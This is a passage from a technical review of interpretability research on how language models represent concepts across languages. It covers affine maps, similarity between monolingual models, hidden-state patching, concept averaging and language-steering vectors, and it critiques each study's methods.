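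An incidental result of the experiment may help explain why squared error is a poor guide to meaning. The axes that accounted for 93% of the output vectors' variance contained, on average, only half the squared length of a concept direction, compared with 76% for a random direction. Concept directions therefore lay disproportionately along low-variance axes. If hidden states follow a similar pattern, a fit dominated by high-variance directions could reconstruct the vectors well and still lose distinctions between concepts. However, the effect was almost absent in Llama-3.2-3B.

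### An affine shortcut through the model

Hernandez and colleagues used affine maps, called linear relational embeddings, to approximate a model's computation. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) applied the method to word forms.

Let F be the computation from a word's middle-layer hidden state s to the final state that predicts the answer, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of its derivatives at an example sᵢ. Close to sᵢ,

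F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) = Jᵢs + (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Averaging Jᵢ over eight examples gives W, and averaging the bracketed term gives b. Eight examples are enough to estimate W because each one provides a complete matrix of derivatives, whereas least squares could not determine W's nearly 17 million entries from eight word pairs.

In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the affine function gave the same next token as the model for 95% of words on average, across 14 relations such as singular to plural. The matrix alone, without b, gave the same token for 90%. On other relations, such as facts and word meanings, the affine function matched the model for 61% of words and the matrix alone for 40%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Xia and Kalita averaged the results from the best-performing layer in each run.

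In tests of other languages in Llama-7B, the affine function matched the model 68% of the time for plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, and the matrix alone matched it 56% of the time. For the typical colour of an object, the affine function matched the model 70% of the time, the matrix alone 19%, and adding a vector to the hidden state 45%. How much multiplication and addition each contribute therefore depends on the relation.

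Each test stayed within one language, and none of the relations was word translation. It seems that no one has tested whether an affine function can replace the computation that takes a model from "dog" to "chien". The experiment would be easy to set up, with eight English–French examples for computing the derivatives and a list of new words for the test. The results for plurals may not predict the outcome, because a plural usually resembles its singular, whereas most translations look nothing like the original word.

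## Models trained separately on one language each

Comparing models trained separately on one language each is the strictest test of whether languages share a geometry. In a multilingual model, English and French pass through the same weights, share tokens for names and numbers, and sometimes appear in the same document, and any of these could make the representations of translations more similar. If one model has seen only English and another only French, a match between their representations has to come from the texts themselves or from the world they describe.

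Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, the representations of different models converge as the models grow and improve, because they all approximate the structure of the same world. If English and French texts describe the same world, good models trained separately on each language should arrange concepts in similar ways.

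*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) was an early test of BERT models, including some trained on a single language. An orthogonal map could align the separate models' vectors for both words and sentences. The similarity of their representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was only slightly lower than in bilingual models, and it was lowest for random networks.

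Zhou and colleagues repeated and extended this test with models that predict the next token. Most of their experiments use the models from *Goldfish*, in which Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained models for 350 languages, each on at most 1 GB of text. These models each have only 125 million parameters, but they often predict text better than much larger multilingual models.

### Similarity between the models

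Zhou and colleagues compared nine Goldfish models: English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. On FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78 over the 36 language pairs and 0.17 after shuffling.

The scores for individual pairs in their appendix don't quite match this summary. They average 0.80 for translations and 0.24 for shuffled sentences. If we use the shuffled score as the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' correction, the corrected score is about 0.74 with either set of scores. The discrepancy matters more for Tatoeba, another collection of translations. The summary lists 0.75 and 0.18, but the individual pairs average 0.68 and 0.28, which lowers the corrected score from 0.70 to 0.56.

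Similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 MB to 1,000 MB. The models trained on the two smallest amounts of text have fewer parameters than the others, but similarity also rose with more text among models of the same size, so the extra parameters can't explain all of the increase.

Languages with similar grammar also had more similar models. The rank correlation between CKA and syntactic distance was −0.64, stronger than for family relationship (−0.37), geographic distance (−0.44) or how poorly the two models predicted text (−0.43). The reported p-value (below 0.001) is probably too low, because each language appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The main text gives a similarity of 0.81 for English–French and 0.64 for Chinese–Arabic, but the appendix gives 0.86 and 0.77, a smaller gap between close and distant languages.

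Surface features of the text could explain part of the gap between translations and shuffled pairs, although Zhou and colleagues argue that they can't, because both conditions use the same sentences. Even without shared tokens, translations tend to match in length and in the names they mention, and shuffling destroys these matches as well as the match in meaning. Comparing untrained English and French networks would show how much these matches contribute to the gap.

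Untrained networks can score higher on CKA than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared different language models and found a score of 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones. The growth in CKA with training data is therefore important evidence for Zhou and colleagues' interpretation, because sentence length and repeated names don't change with the amount of text a model has seen.

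The result also holds beyond the Goldfish family. Zhou and colleagues compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. Shared architecture doesn't seem to explain the similarity, since the English and Portuguese models scored 0.84 with different architectures, higher than the 0.70 for the English and Chinese models, which have the same architecture.

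Among the Goldfish models, CKA was almost flat across the layers, without the middle-layer peak common in multilingual models. CKA between the English Goldfish model and another English model of the same size was lowest in the middle layers. Two models can therefore have different middle-layer representations even if both learned English.

### A rotation from one model to another

For each pair of Goldfish models, Zhou and colleagues fitted maps on about 4,000 sentences and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table gives the averages for the last layer.

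| Map | P@1 among test sentences | P@1 among all sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |
| Procrustes | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |

The identity map's failure is expected, because nothing in separate training makes two models store "dog" along the same direction. In Doshi and colleagues' artificial languages, even a single network needed mixed-language text to store the same meaning along the same direction across languages.

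An accuracy of 88.7% on unseen sentences is strong evidence for a simple map, since a map that had only memorised its training pairs would score close to chance. But the sentences were split at random, so the test sentences may share concepts with the training sentences, which makes this a weaker test than one using only new concepts.

The rotation worked best in the middle layers. In a search among all the sentences, using it found 98.1% of French translations at layer 8 and 98.7% of Russian ones at layer 6. The best figure for Arabic was 92.2%.

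#### How a worse fit can find more translations

Zhou and colleagues attribute the affine map's lower P@1 to its distortion of angles. Least squares also shrinks uncertain predictions toward the mean, which probably contributes too. For example, suppose both languages have a variance of 1 along one axis, and the positions of translations along it have a correlation of 0.5. A rotation that leaves the English position unchanged gives an average squared error of 1, no better than always guessing the mean. Least squares halves the position and reduces the error to 0.75. But the halved positions lie closer together, so this axis has less influence on a search by cosine similarity. If sentences differ along many axes like this one, least squares suppresses much of the information that distinguishes them.

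#### What the rotation leaves over

The rotation leaves a large error. At layer 8, the norm of the error (the square root of the sum of squares) was 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target states for maps from English to French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. If English and target states are about equally long, a typical rotated state is still 46 to 55 degrees from the state of its translation, though the states of other sentences are usually even further away.

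Zhou and colleagues found that this error effectively occupies 147 to 246 directions, compared with 43 to 67 for the target states. Correcting a few directions would therefore not remove it.

They also argue that the error does little harm because most of it lies in directions where the target model stores little. For French, 73% of the error was outside the 50 directions in which French states vary most. But those 50 directions are only 6.5% of the model's 768 dimensions, so 93.5% of an evenly spread error would fall outside them. The 50 directions contain 27% of the error, about four times their even share. Directions with little variance can also matter to a model, as the experiments on whitening suggested.

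A more flexible map may still fit part of a high-rank error. The affine map's squared error at the last layer was 36% lower than the rotation's, though some of that reduction comes only from shrinking uncertain predictions.

A natural baseline, the error that a rotation leaves between two English models, is missing. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted linear maps between models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data. Predictions made through the map were close to the original ones but did not match the receiving model's full performance. Some of the mismatch between English and French models may therefore be unrelated to language.

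Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) include such a baseline in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They then used 3,000 common English words to fit rotations between pairs of models, and tested the rotations by comparing where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective.

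English-only models disagreed more with bilingual models than with other English-only models trained from different random seeds, and the disagreement was greatest in the middle layers. The median excess disagreement was 0.16 to 0.18 when both models had seen the same amount of English. It was 0.32 to 0.53 when they had trained for equally long, which meant the bilingual model had seen half as much English.

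So training on a second language can change how a model arranges English concepts in a way that a rotation can't undo. We should expect models with no language in common to differ at least as much, even if a rotation finds most translations.

### Moving facts between models

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model can use another's rotated hidden states. They wrote prompts about the capitals of 30 countries in six languages. For example, the English model was given "The capital of Japan is" and the German model was given "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". The researchers rotated the English hidden states for "Japan" and used them to replace the German ones for "Frankreich", from a chosen layer up to the last. They counted a success if this raised the probability that the German model gave to Tokyo.

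The rotations were fitted on averages over whole sentences and reused here for single words in a new task. From English into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, 66% to 85% of swaps succeeded, compared with 76% to 98% of swaps within a single model, which need no rotation. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states scored about 50%, and real English states without rotation scored below 50%.

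The table shows the success rates for seven relations from English to German, with every swap starting at layer 2.

| Relation | Pairs | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City → country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country → continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
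| Work → author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

Rotated states did better than random vectors in every row. For composers and inventors, they also scored higher than the German model's own states, so the within-model score isn't an upper limit. But both sets are small, and the English model may encode more information about inventors.

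#### What counts as success

Zhou and colleagues describe successful swaps as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure can count a swap as successful even when the top answer doesn't change. For example, a swap counts if Tokyo's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while Paris remains the top answer. The measure also considers only the first token of the answer.

A more serious problem is that a swap could succeed even if the rotated state contains no information about Japan. If the state only conveys "a country other than France", the German model would give less probability to Paris and more to other capitals, including Tokyo. Random vectors don't control for this, because they don't represent any country. A better control would insert the rotated state for a third country, such as Brazil, and check whether Tokyo's probability rises less than with the state for Japan.

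The 50% line is not a reliable chance level either. Random vectors scored anywhere from 5.3% to 64.3%, depending on the relation.

The choice of starting layer also raises the headline figures. For each language, the researchers tried layers 1 to 8 and reported the one that best separated the conditions on the same facts used for the final score. For German, fixing the start at layer 2 lowers the success rate from 85% to 79.7%, which is still far above the rate for random vectors. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the 870 pairs are combinations of only 30 facts.

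#### Why the affine map dropped out

Zhou and colleagues left the affine map out of the main results. They explain in the appendix that it raised the probability of both capitals, and in cases like the example, it often raised Paris, the original capital, more than Tokyo, the new one. They therefore used a stricter test, which required the new capital's probability to rise more than the original's, and the map failed it.

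This is a sensible measure, but they don't give the rotation's score on it, so we can't tell how much better the rotation is on equal terms. The affine map may also have failed for a reason specific to this test. It was fitted to sentence averages, and single words can lie well outside their range, where an affine map, unlike a rotation, may stretch a vector too much.

#### Patching without a map

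*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, also patches hidden states between Goldfish models, but it uses no fitted map and reports a different result. The patched states moved predictions in the expected direction, most strongly in early and intermediate layers.

This is hard to reconcile with the below-chance scores for unrotated states in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The scores suggest that an unrotated state consistently pushes the German model away from the right answer, but unrelated coordinates don't explain why it would push away from Tokyo in particular. More likely, the English states for different countries resemble one another and so have a similar effect on the German model. If that effect lowers the probability of capitals in general, most swaps fail.

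The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues also replaced the states in all the late layers. Another possibility is that the Goldfish models started from the same random weights and still share some coordinates, especially in early layers. Repeating the experiment with different starting weights would test this. Until then, the identity map's 0.2% accuracy is a good reason to doubt that separately trained models can generally use each other's states unchanged.

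### Possible explanations

One mundane possible explanation is contamination, since even a supposedly French corpus contains some English. Zhou and colleagues ran a language-identification program on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus. It confidently identified at most 0.1% of lines as English in any of the eight non-English corpora in the main analysis. At that rate, 1,000 MB of text would contain about 1 MB of English, which is less than the entire training set of the smallest models.

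A line-by-line check misses English phrases inside French or Hindi lines, and the Arabic and Hindi corpora had more text from other languages (2.0% and 0.8%). Still, such small amounts are unlikely to explain similarities this large. The evidence is weaker for Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, four low-resource languages that Zhou and colleagues compared with English. The gap between translations and shuffled pairs was 0.39 to 0.58, but the Swahili corpus was 1.5% English. The audit didn't cover the five larger models.

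Two explanations remain, and they are hard to separate. The models may converge because their texts describe the same world, as the platonic hypothesis claims, or because the languages themselves have similar grammatical categories and ways of building sentences.

The correlation with syntactic distance seems to favour similarity between the languages as the explanation, but it could also reflect similar subject matter, because speakers of related languages often live near one another and write about the same places and events. The patching results involve facts about capitals and authors, so they support the explanation that the texts describe the same world, but only if the swaps transfer the specific fact.

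Doshi and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages show that shared structure is enough, in principle, to give translations similar representations. When they trained a separate network on each language, translations had similar representations in the middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more of their abstract rules. In a single network trained on both languages, similarity also grew with the amount of training text, because a network with little data learns only the lower rules, which differ between languages. These results match three of the patterns in the Goldfish models: the similarity between translations, the effect of related languages and the growth with data. But the abstract rules could stand for either grammar or facts about the world, so the theory is compatible with both explanations.

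*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) uses brain scans to link separately trained models. The scans came from 113 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and each BERT model was trained on one of these languages. The researchers fitted the English model to an English listener's brain activity, then tested its predictions on French and Chinese listeners. They conclude that the languages share a conceptual space. This approach doesn't need a map fitted on translations, but all three groups heard the same story, so it can't separate the effects of the world from those of language either.

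A more controlled test would train two French models on equal amounts of text, one on the same topics as an English model and the other on different topics. If models match mainly because their texts describe the same world, the French model trained on the same topics should match the English model much better.

The evidence for a working map also comes from very small models. Zhou and colleagues fitted maps and patched states only between Goldfish models, and every patch went from English into another high-resource language. They measured only similarity for the five larger models and the low-resource languages. They expect the pattern to continue in models with 7 billion parameters or more, but most large models that developers call monolingual were also trained on some text in other languages.

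## Swapping concepts between prompts in different languages

The fact swaps between Goldfish models are modeled on an experiment inside a single multilingual model. Dumas and colleagues had Llama 2 7B translate single words, copied hidden states from one translation prompt into another, and recorded which word the model then predicted. The method needs no fitted map because both prompts run through the same weights. It tests whether the model can use a concept from a word in one language while translating between two others.

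### Book and lemon

One prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word "Buch" (book). It lists five other German words with their Italian translations, then gives "Buch" and stops after the opening quotation mark of the Italian answer, so the model should continue with "libro". The other prompt has the same layout but asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "citron" (lemon), which is 柠檬.

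The two prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, so the answer after a swap shows what the copied state contributed. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the next token. For each concept in each language, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a suitable word, including synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They left out pairs of concepts whose words could start with the same token, and averaged results over 200 pairs of prompts.

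The experiment used two kinds of swap. The first copied the state of the final quotation mark from the book prompt into the lemon prompt at one layer. The second copied the state of the last token of "Buch" onto the last token of "citron", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The table shows the most likely answer to the lemon prompt. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Position of the swap | Layer | Answer | What changed |
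|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon in Chinese) | Nothing |
| Quotation mark | 12–16 | limone (lemon in Italian) | Language |
| Quotation mark | 17–31 | libro (book in Italian) | Both |
| Word to translate | Starting at 0–15 | 书 (book in Chinese) | Concept |
| Word to translate | Starting at 16 or later | 柠檬 (lemon in Chinese) | Nothing |

Up to layer 11, the state of the quotation mark seems only to mark where the answer goes. The researchers checked this by copying in the state from prompts that listed random words in random languages and so had no right answer, and the model still translated "citron" correctly. From layer 12 the state determines the output language, and from about layer 16 it also determines the concept. Between those layers, the model answers "limone" because the copied state sets the language to Italian while the concept still comes from the original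 prompt.

This intermediate stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so those models probably determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

The order also depends on the task. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) swapped the state of the last token between factual sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of", in English and other languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models, this state first encoded the relation ("capital of"), then the output language, and then the answer. This result is compatible with that of Dumas and colleagues, although they describe it as the opposite of their order. The output language is part of the task in a translation prompt, as the relation is in a factual sentence, so in both cases the last token's state encodes the task before the answer.

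### Why the word swap covers a span of layers

If the researchers replaced the state of "citron" at layer 5 only, later layers would keep updating it with information from the rest of the lemon prompt. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same design, warn that later computation suppresses a single-layer patch. The model also copies the concept into the quotation mark's state over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, so "book" has to be available at each of them. A swap that starts at layer 16 or later probably fails because the quotation mark's state already contains too much of "lemon".

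Swapping a span of layers locates the concept less precisely. Swaps starting at layer 0 and at layer 15 both work, so swapping the states from layer 15 onwards is sufficient, but the experiment doesn't show where the model first forms the concept.

### Stored together or separately

Producing 书 from the state of "Buch" doesn't show that the model stores concept and language separately. It might store "book in German" as a unit and have a procedure for translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore compare two hypotheses:

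- If concept and language are separate, the model needs one procedure per output language to turn a concept into a word. Ten languages need ten procedures.
- If they are entangled, the model needs a procedure for each pair of input and output languages. Ten languages need 90.

The test is to average a concept's states over several input languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

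average state = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives intact. If the two are entangled, the researchers expected the average to be an incoherent mixture that none of the 90 procedures could handle.

For each concept, they averaged the states from five prompts, with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and outputs in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Inserting this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt made the correct Chinese word more likely than inserting the state from a single German-to-Italian prompt. The same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

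This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the model has to use the average to produce a word, whereas a similarity score can be high for information that the model ignores. The average also depends on where translations lie, not only on how each language arranges its concepts. In the earlier example with dog, cat and house, the French arrangement was the English one rotated by a quarter turn, and CKA was exactly 1. The average of the English and French vectors for "dog" is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which is equally far from English "dog" and English "cat", so a procedure that reads English coordinates couldn't distinguish the two. The success of averaging is therefore evidence against large rotations between the languages in these layers.

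### Other explanations for the improvement

Averaging may improve translation by reducing noise. In the additive model, the interaction part differs by language, so averaging over five languages shrinks it and leaves the concept part unchanged. In Mathewson's figures for isolated words in NLLB-200, the interaction accounts for 29.6% of the variance and the concept part for 44.7%. If the interaction were independent between languages, averaging would reduce it to about 6% of the original variance. Averaging can therefore succeed even when the interaction is large. The experiment shows that the model can use the shared part of a concept, but it doesn't show that each language's own state contains little else.

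The gain seems to require averaging over different languages. When Dumas and colleagues averaged the states of the same German word over five prompts with different German–Italian examples, they found no improvement. This makes noise from the example words in the prompt a less likely explanation.

Ambiguous words would also produce this pattern. The German word "Hahn" can mean a rooster or a tap, and changing the examples around it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian use different words for the two meanings, so an average over all five languages favours the intended one.

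The choice of languages is also a problem because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. The average therefore already contained the model's state for 书, which may have made it easier for the model to repeat that word than to express a language-neutral concept in Chinese.

Entangled concepts might also survive averaging, contrary to what the researchers assumed. If the model stored "book" along a different direction for each language, the average would contain all five versions at a fifth of their strength. Five separate translation procedures could then each use their own version and raise the probability of 书. Dumas and colleagues themselves compare the effect of averaging to a majority vote.

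The length of the average vector could help show whether the five languages share a representation of a concept or have separate ones. If the concept's vectors in the five languages were equally long and at right angles to each other, the concept-specific part of their average would be only 45% as long as in a single language. With a cosine of 0.8 between languages, it would be 92% as long. Schut, Gal and Farquhar found cosines of about 0.8 for topic vectors in four other models, which favours a shared representation. Similarity and patching together therefore give stronger evidence for shared concepts than either does alone.

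### When shared concepts appear in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test on 26 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns covering 398 concepts, with human translations, and started each swap at layer 10. They let the model generate up to five tokens and checked the whole word, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may start with the same token.

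The averages covered 30 to 56 language pairs, depending on the prompt that received the swap. They left out English and both languages of that prompt, so unlike in the earlier experiment, the answer's own language couldn't contribute. However, the averages for Mandarin Chinese answers still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin. The tests with Russian answers don't have this problem.

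For most language pairs, the model produced the swapped concept correctly at least as often as it produced the correct word in ordinary translation. This held from early in training, but the comparison means little at the first checkpoint, after about 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens, because many outputs at the first two checkpoints were gibberish. A safer reading is that shared concepts appear at about the same time as the ability to translate words.

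Körner and colleagues also tested whether the model first learns separate concepts for each language and merges them later. They took states from a prompt in which the model only had to repeat an English word. If the model learned English concepts first, these English states should have worked well before the averages over other languages did. With English answers, the English states did work best at first, but the averages were not far behind. With Chinese and Russian answers, the English states worked no better than the averages, and sometimes worse. This is fairly good evidence that EuroLLM does not go through a long stage of separate concepts.

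Two larger models provide weaker evidence about timing:

- Apertus 8B, a highly multilingual model, already passed the test at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. Shared concepts must have appeared earlier, but the checkpoints can't show when.
- OLMo-2 7B learned from a mostly English corpus. Its accuracy with averaged concepts rose during training, but English states generally worked better.

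#### Differences between languages

In EuroLLM, the language of the answer mattered more than the language of the word being translated. Compared with ordinary translation, swapping helped most with English answers, less with Chinese and least with Russian. This order matches the languages' shares of the training data, in which English made up 50% for most of training, Chinese 3–4% and Russian 2–3%. Körner and colleagues conclude that languages with more data are better aligned with the shared concepts.

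Three output languages are too few to establish this, and Russian grammar complicates the comparison. Russian nouns have many forms, and the automatic scoring marked the correct noun as an error if it was in the wrong form. These errors made up a larger share for Russian than for the other two languages.

Accuracy also depended on how common the concept or word was. When the answers were in English, the model got common concepts right early in training but almost never produced some of the rare ones. For the rarest French and Spanish words, swapping gave more wrong answers than ordinary translation did.

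In the last 10% of training, translation improved for languages with less data, and swapping concepts produced the exact expected word more often. The researchers suggest this happened because the training data now included sentences aligned across many languages, rather than mainly with English. But the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the aligned sentences.

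#### Gains that don't come from better translation

Native speakers also examined the answers by hand, all of them for English and Chinese, and those for 111 concepts in Russian. They found that some of the apparent gains came from a change in how the model treated ambiguous or familiar-looking words:

- French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. In ordinary translation the model answered "avocado", and after the swap it gave the expected "attorney".
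- The model copied French "tour" into English unchanged, since "tour" is also an English word. After the swap, it answered "tower".

In both cases, the two runs used different inputs. Ordinary translation starts from the French word, while the swapped state comes from other languages, such as Spanish, whose word for a lawyer, "abogado", doesn't also mean an avocado. The score is therefore higher because the input is easier, not because the model translates better.

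The same objection applies to the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, but it doesn't undermine the main result. The model still has to turn a state averaged over words in Spanish, Polish, Finnish and other languages into the English word "attorney". Its ability to do this is the evidence for shared concepts, and doing it better than ordinary translation adds little to that evidence.

A control supports this reading. When Körner and colleagues took the state from a prompt in the same two languages as the receiving prompt, accuracy was about the same as in ordinary translation or lower, so swapping alone doesn't help. The drop in accuracy also suggests that the swap doesn't completely erase the original word.

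The wrong answers were more often partly right than completely wrong, for example "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt". Strict scoring gives these answers no credit, so it understates how much of the meaning the average preserves.

### Scripts and longer answers

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the test to compare scripts in Gemma 2 9B. They swapped concepts from Hindi-to-Italian prompts into Malayalam-to-Italian ones, with the Hindi words either in their usual script or in Latin letters. At every layer, the two versions made the swapped concept about equally likely. The same was true of averages over several Indian languages.

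The model can therefore use native and romanised text in the same way, despite the small neuron overlap that Verma and colleagues found between them. But equal success with both scripts doesn't show that they produce the same state, because the model might be able to use two different states.

Dumas and colleagues also tested answers longer than a word. They inserted a concept's averaged state into a prompt that listed words with their definitions, and had the model write a definition in English, Chinese or French. A separate program compared the model's definitions with dictionary definitions. The model's definitions scored at least as well as those it wrote when given the word directly. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts. The averaged state therefore contains enough information for the model to describe the concept, not just to produce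 one word in each language.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) copied the outputs of selected attention heads, rather than whole hidden states, from one prompt to another while generating ten tokens. When they copied outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama 2 7B produced the Chinese word for "child". They accepted any answer that contained the correct word or formed part of it, so they may have counted some incomplete words as correct.

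### From words to sentences

In all of these translation experiments, the model translates one word after five examples of the same task. The examples may lead it to use a shared representation that matters less in ordinary conversation. Dumas and colleagues used only nouns for things that are easy to picture, and Körner and colleagues used a wider range of nouns. Verbs, function words, and concepts that few languages have a word for, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), may behave differently. The models are also fairly small, mostly between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, with Llama 2 70B as the main exception.

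Experiments with factual sentences come closest to a test on natural text. Fierro and colleagues found that the state of the last token in an English sentence could direct the model to the right fact about a subject named in another language. This suggests that the model represents subjects and relations largely independently of language, but the answer was again a single name or word.

Swapping the meaning of a whole sentence is harder, because no single token before the end of the sentence contains all of it. If a researcher replaced only the state of "dog" in "the dog chased the cat", the other tokens would still contain information about the original dog, and a translation might need a different word order. Körner and colleagues leave sentence translation to future work.

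## Adding a language shift or a rotation inside a running model

Concept swaps replace a hidden state with one from another run. If a simple map connects two languages, applying the same operation to every word in a running model should also change the output's language and keep its meaning. Several groups have tried this with shifts and rotations, mostly to fix practical problems such as answers in the wrong language. Their results support such a map only if both effects occur, and many of the experiments test only one.

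### Shifting the answer into another language

When a user asks Llama 3.1 8B a question in French and requests an answer in German, the model often answers in French. Sterz and colleagues correct this with ReCoVeR, which uses language vectors computed from parallel sentences. At every layer, it changes the hidden state h of every token except the first:

h′ = h + α(r_German − r_French) / ‖r_German − r_French‖

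Here r is a language's vector, and α sets the length of the shift. The shift in earlier sections moves French states onto the German mean once, whereas ReCoVeR shifts states in the same direction by a chosen distance at each layer.

The table shows results for questions in seven languages, with answers requested in another language. Each cell gives the percentage of lines in the requested language, then the percentage of answers that were both correct and in that language.

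| Model | No steering | ReCoVeR | ReCoVeR with a trained correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 / 16.6 | 93.7 / 25.4 | 91.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0 / 27.8 | 88.1 / 32.1 | 90.9 / 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 / 17.9 | 76.1 / 27.4 | 83.0 / 29.4 |

The shift clearly changes the language, but correct answers did not rise in proportion. Without steering, the second figure is about half the first in all three models. With ReCoVeR, it is 27% to 36% of the first. One possible explanation is that the models already followed the instruction on the easier questions, so the answers that switched language were more often already wrong before steering.

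That can't explain the results for Basque and Swahili. When Llama had to answer in Swahili, ReCoVeR raised the share of lines in Swahili from 38.6% to 72.4%, but the share of correct Swahili answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. The share of correct Basque answers fell from 16.2% to 13.7%. The shift must have made some previously correct answers wrong.

Sterz and colleagues conclude that ReCoVeR largely preserves task performance. In a multiple-choice test in five languages, Llama's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model only had to output the letter of an option, so the test shows that it could still understand the questions but doesn't show whether it could express an answer in another language. In one of their examples, Llama was asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French. It named Proxima Centauri, in German. With ReCoVeR, it responded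 in ungrammatical French and changed its answer to the Sun, which is correct.

They also removed the request for a particular language from the prompt. For Llama and Gemma, the shift alone changed the language more reliably than the written instruction did. The language vector can therefore replace an instruction, much as the function vectors in the first section did.

### Moving along a single axis

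In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested whether one direction per layer is enough. He used two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 20,000 sentence pairs each for English–Chinese and English–Spanish. At each layer, he computed the 150 directions in which the hidden states varied most and chose the one that best separated the two languages.

The criterion was Cohen's d, the distance between two means divided by the spread within each group. If the states are normally distributed along the axis, a d of 2 is enough to identify the language 84% of the time, and a d of 4 gives 98%. Choosing the best of 150 directions doesn't guarantee a high d, and a high d wouldn't show that the model uses the axis. For that, Srivastav moved the states along it:

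h′ = h + αΔd

In this formula, d is the axis (a vector of length 1) and Δ is the average distance between the languages along it, so α = 1 moves a state by that distance.

Shifting the activations of English prompts towards Chinese at layer 18 of Qwen, with α = 5, made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Shifting Chinese prompts towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. The method also worked with Spanish, which uses the same alphabet as English, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of script. Random vectors had more effect in Llama's later layers, so the evidence for a specific language direction is weaker there.

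The best layers for steering depended on the languages. English-to-Chinese steering in Qwen worked well in layers 17 to 23 and poorly around layer 12, while English-to-Spanish steering worked in layers 5 to 7 and again in layers 17 to 21. Steering at the last layer changed the language very easily but tended to produce repetitive text.

Most successful settings had α between 2 and 5, so the shift was several times the real distance between the languages along the axis. This could be because the axis contains only part of the difference between the language means, or because later layers partly undo the change. In either case, moving along the axis can control the output language without putting an English state where its Chinese counterpart would be.

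Srivastav also removed the axis by setting every state's position along it to the overall average. At Qwen's last layer, this reduced the share of Chinese characters in the output for Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 17.6%. He concludes that the model defaults to English once the language signal is gone. But the average of equal amounts of English and Chinese text lies halfway between the two languages, so the operation also pushes Chinese states towards English. The result still suggests that the model is more likely to produce English at the midpoint.

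#### Did the meaning survive?

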